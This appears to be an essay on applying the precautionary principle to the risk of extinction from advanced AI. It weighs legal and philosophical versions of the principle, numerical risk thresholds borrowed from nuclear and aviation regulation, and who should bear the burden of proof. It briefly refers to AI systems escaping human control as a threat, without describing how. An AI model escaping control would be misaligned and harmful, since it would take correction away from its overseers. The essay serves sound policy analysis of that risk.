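Governments often face threats whose probability nobody knows, and many laws and treaties include some version of the *precautionary principle* for such cases. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which states agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A sceptic can hardly object to this version, which rules out the excuse that nobody has proved AI dangerous but doesn't specify how much precaution to take.

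The strong version, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, isn't limited to serious or irreversible threats. It shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates a possible risk, who must show that the risk is acceptable. Under it, regulators should step in even if they can't show that harm is likely.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this version "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Launching an AI system, for example, might kill everyone, but delaying it might let people die of diseases it could have cured. A regulator who had to forbid anything that might cause serious harm would have to forbid both.

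Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version doesn't require eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. He thinks it mainly makes companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. That answers Sunstein if regulators can accept evidence that a product is safe enough. It leaves open how much evidence is enough, and a rule that required proof of perfect safety would have the problem Sunstein describes.

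The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more exact reply, that a precaution should be *consistent*, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also forbid it. We therefore have to decide how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, before the principle applies, and then judge the precaution by the same standard. Suppose the principle applies to any scientifically plausible way of killing everyone. There are plausible accounts of how an advanced AI system could do that, but hardly any of how a month of private testing could, so the principle recommends the test and doesn't forbid it. The principle might not recommend a pause that would let a reckless rival take the lead. Steel adds that among consistent precautions we should prefer the less burdensome ones.

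Other versions apply only to catastrophes. Under Stephen Gardiner's *core precautionary principle*, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could not accept some of the outcomes possible under the other options. The possible outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes the mugger's demon. Jeroen Hopster reports that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this last condition.

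Gardiner's second condition is hard to meet for AI. Someone dying of cancer cares a great deal about gains beyond what she has now, so his principle doesn't clearly require her to reject advanced AI altogether. It fits a short test better, because a test only delays the gains, though a patient with only weeks to live might still object. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that any single rule captures our intuitions about precaution, and finds that a handful of practices from navigation do better together. Developers might likewise do better with a set of working habits, such as leaving a margin for error and stopping when instruments disagree, than with one principle meant to cover everything.

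Sunstein himself accepts a version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that critics of AI regulation often cite his work but leave out this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Sunstein favours a large margin of safety when people face a possible catastrophe and can't assign it a probability, and he thinks regulators should achieve that margin by the least costly means.

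Both Gardiner and Sunstein limit their principles to cases without usable probabilities, so a developer with a definite credence of 0.01 percent could say that neither applies to her. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that we should give more weight to worse outcomes even when we know their probabilities. If she gave extinction twice the weight that its probability alone would justify, every break-even credence would halve. The $100 billion measure would then break even at 0.006 percent, which is below her credence, so she would have to take it. But this argument doesn't determine how much extra weight is right, and two people with the same credence could reasonably choose differently.

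### One release or all of them

Vredenburgh raises a problem for even a careful version of the precautionary principle in her response to *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work out the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. One way is a ban that people adopt after reflecting on the danger. Vredenburgh doubts that the principle supports such a ban, because what it requires depends on which choices we consider together. Each new system may add very little risk and bring large benefits, so the principle may never require a decision maker to stop if she considers one system at a time, but it probably will if she considers the whole series. The principle doesn't specify which she should do, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the shorter view, as they have with climate change.

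Cappelen and his co-authors accept this as a point about politics but think an ideal version of the principle would require a ban at some stage. This year's development makes next year's more likely, because people build AI into their work and find it hard to remove. A decision maker should therefore count both the immediate dangers of her choice and the later ones it makes more likely. The accumulated risk will also pass the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

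Their second argument assumes that the risk keeps growing, which a sceptic may deny. The first is harder to reject, because if each release makes the next one more likely, a developer who assesses each release on its own leaves out one of its effects. She can deal with Vredenburgh's problem as she would with an absolute threshold, by setting one limit for the whole project before she starts. If she sets the limit at a total risk of 0.1 percent and judges that her first three releases have used 0.06 percent, she has 0.04 percent left, however small the risk of the next release looks by itself. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but she is much less likely to choose it to suit a product she is about to sell.

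### Whether governments must act

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk is real. They rely first on the precautionary principle, which states have written into treaties on climate, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals. International judges have connected this principle with *due diligence*, the duty to take reasonable steps against harm. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this duty applies when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues also rely on the right to life, which they think requires states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials.

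The argument is strongest as a case for investigating. A government that refused to investigate warnings from leading researchers would struggle to claim that it had taken reasonable steps. Whether the argument supports further precautions is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the precautionary principle remains unclear, and some lawyers think it has no general force outside environmental law. On a weaker reading, the principle permits states to regulate but doesn't oblige them to. The obligation falls on states because international human rights law doesn't yet bind private companies directly, so it would affect developers only through the laws their governments pass.

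One opponent, John McGinnis, thinks governments should wait because the benefits of AI are certain, the existential danger is speculative, and regulators will know more later. A representative of the small island states answered a similar argument in the 1991 climate negotiations by saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Waiting also doesn't produce knowledge by itself, because somebody has to run the tests and report the incidents, and companies may not do enough of either unless a government requires it.

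### Safety limits in other industries

Some industries set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator has to make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means adding safeguards until the cost of adding more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

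The next table compares the yearly risks calculated earlier with the British limits, assuming the danger is either spread evenly to 2100 or concentrated in one decade.

| Credence | Yearly risk to 2100 | Under the nuclear limits | Yearly risk in one decade | Under the nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 7,400 | unacceptable | 1 in 1,000 | unacceptable |
| 0.38% | 1 in 19,500 | reduce as far as practicable | 1 in 2,600 | unacceptable |
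| 0.01% | 1 in 740,000 | reduce as far as practicable | 1 in 100,000 | reduce as far as practicable |

None of the three credences counts as broadly acceptable under these limits, which concern the risk to one person. Regulators usually set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Even a credence of 0.01 percent, spread over the years to 2100, gives a yearly probability above the most lenient of these limits, and extinction would kill eight million times as many people as such an accident.

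A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 percent does not necessarily have to stop. When American regulators set their nuclear limits, they compared nuclear power with coal, which could supply the same electricity. Advanced AI may offer benefits that nothing else could, and Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify looser limits.

The rule about grossly disproportionate costs is easier to transfer, and it changes the break-even formula. If "grossly" means three times, a precaution is required unless it costs more than three times the value of the lives it is expected to save. The $100 billion measure then breaks even at 0.004 percent, so the person with a credence of 0.01 percent has to take it. That seems fair when a company is spending money to protect strangers, but it is harder to defend when the precaution is a delay that lets patients die, because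 the rule would count each of their deaths as only a third as bad as a death from AI.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warns that in a standard risk assessment, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. No cost could then be disproportionate, so a developer would have to spend everything she had on an arbitrarily small reduction in risk. The problem resembles Pascal's mugging, and she can avoid it by counting only people now alive.

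### Numbers for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Most have used *capability thresholds*, which describe what a system can do, rather than *risk thresholds*, which limit the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because people care about harm and not about capabilities as such. They also think setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

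Under the proposed compromise, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and finally uses tests for those capabilities to make its decisions. It should treat the numerical limit as one consideration among several until risk estimates improve.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that thresholds for AI risk remain largely qualitative or based on capabilities. One example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which is too vague to enforce consistently. Anterola and colleagues try to put numbers on such phrases by multiplying the yearly number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success, with and without AI. For example, if there were ten attempted attacks a year and each success killed 1,000 people, AI that raised the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent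 would add 100 expected deaths a year. They made similar estimates for cyberattacks, using rough assumptions, but found too little evidence to set a limit for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm as a measure and proposed watching for a sharp rise in the speed of progress.

None of this yields a limit for extinction, because there is no record of attempted attacks to multiply for a system that escapes human control. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Stuart Russell suggests that we might accept a 1-in-100-million risk of extinction, similar to the risk from an asteroid. If that is a yearly limit, a credence of 0.01 percent spread evenly to 2100 gives a yearly risk about 135 times the limit. Given the credence of any sceptic considered here, the limit would rule out building advanced AI. No present test could show that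 a system met it, since the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far greater than 1 in 100 million.

Companies also measure risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises their inconsistent use of marginal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that sets its thresholds by how far a system would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Two companies with equally dangerous systems could then both stay below the threshold, because neither system is unique. Koessler and colleagues see the same danger when companies include their rivals' expected systems in the baseline, because each company can then justify being reckless by expecting the others to be.

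### Who should have to prove what

Russell wants developers to show that the risk of losing control of a system is below a defined limit before they release it. Druzin and colleagues also favour putting the burden of proof on developers, though they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, about factories on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

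There is a good practical reason to reverse the burden of proof for AI. A judge in an earlier case about nuclear tests reasoned that whoever threatens the damage may hold most of the information about it. An AI company likewise knows how it trained its system and which tests the system failed. If outsiders had to prove the danger first, the company could protect itself by not investigating, or by keeping the results private.

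A company should have to prove only what it can prove. Nobody can show that a new system has no chance of causing extinction, so a rule requiring this would amount to a ban. But a company can show what it tested for, what it found, and why any further precaution wouldn't be worthwhile. It might meet that standard without a long delay at a credence of 0.01 percent, but at 1 percent it would also have to explain why it wasn't waiting two months to halve the risk.

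She shouldn't be the only judge of her evidence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would also place independent examiners inside companies to check the safeguards. In Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, former OpenAI employee David Robinson calls for several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. Examiners would need to check that the layers are separate, because several safeguards, like several reassuring arguments, can share the same flaw.

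People who propose drastic precautions should also have to justify them. A ten-year halt would make sick people wait ten years longer for possible cures, so its advocates should be able to explain why it would work and what researchers would do with the time. It would be unreasonable to demand a similar case for a two-week test, and a developer who wants to skip one should have to explain why.
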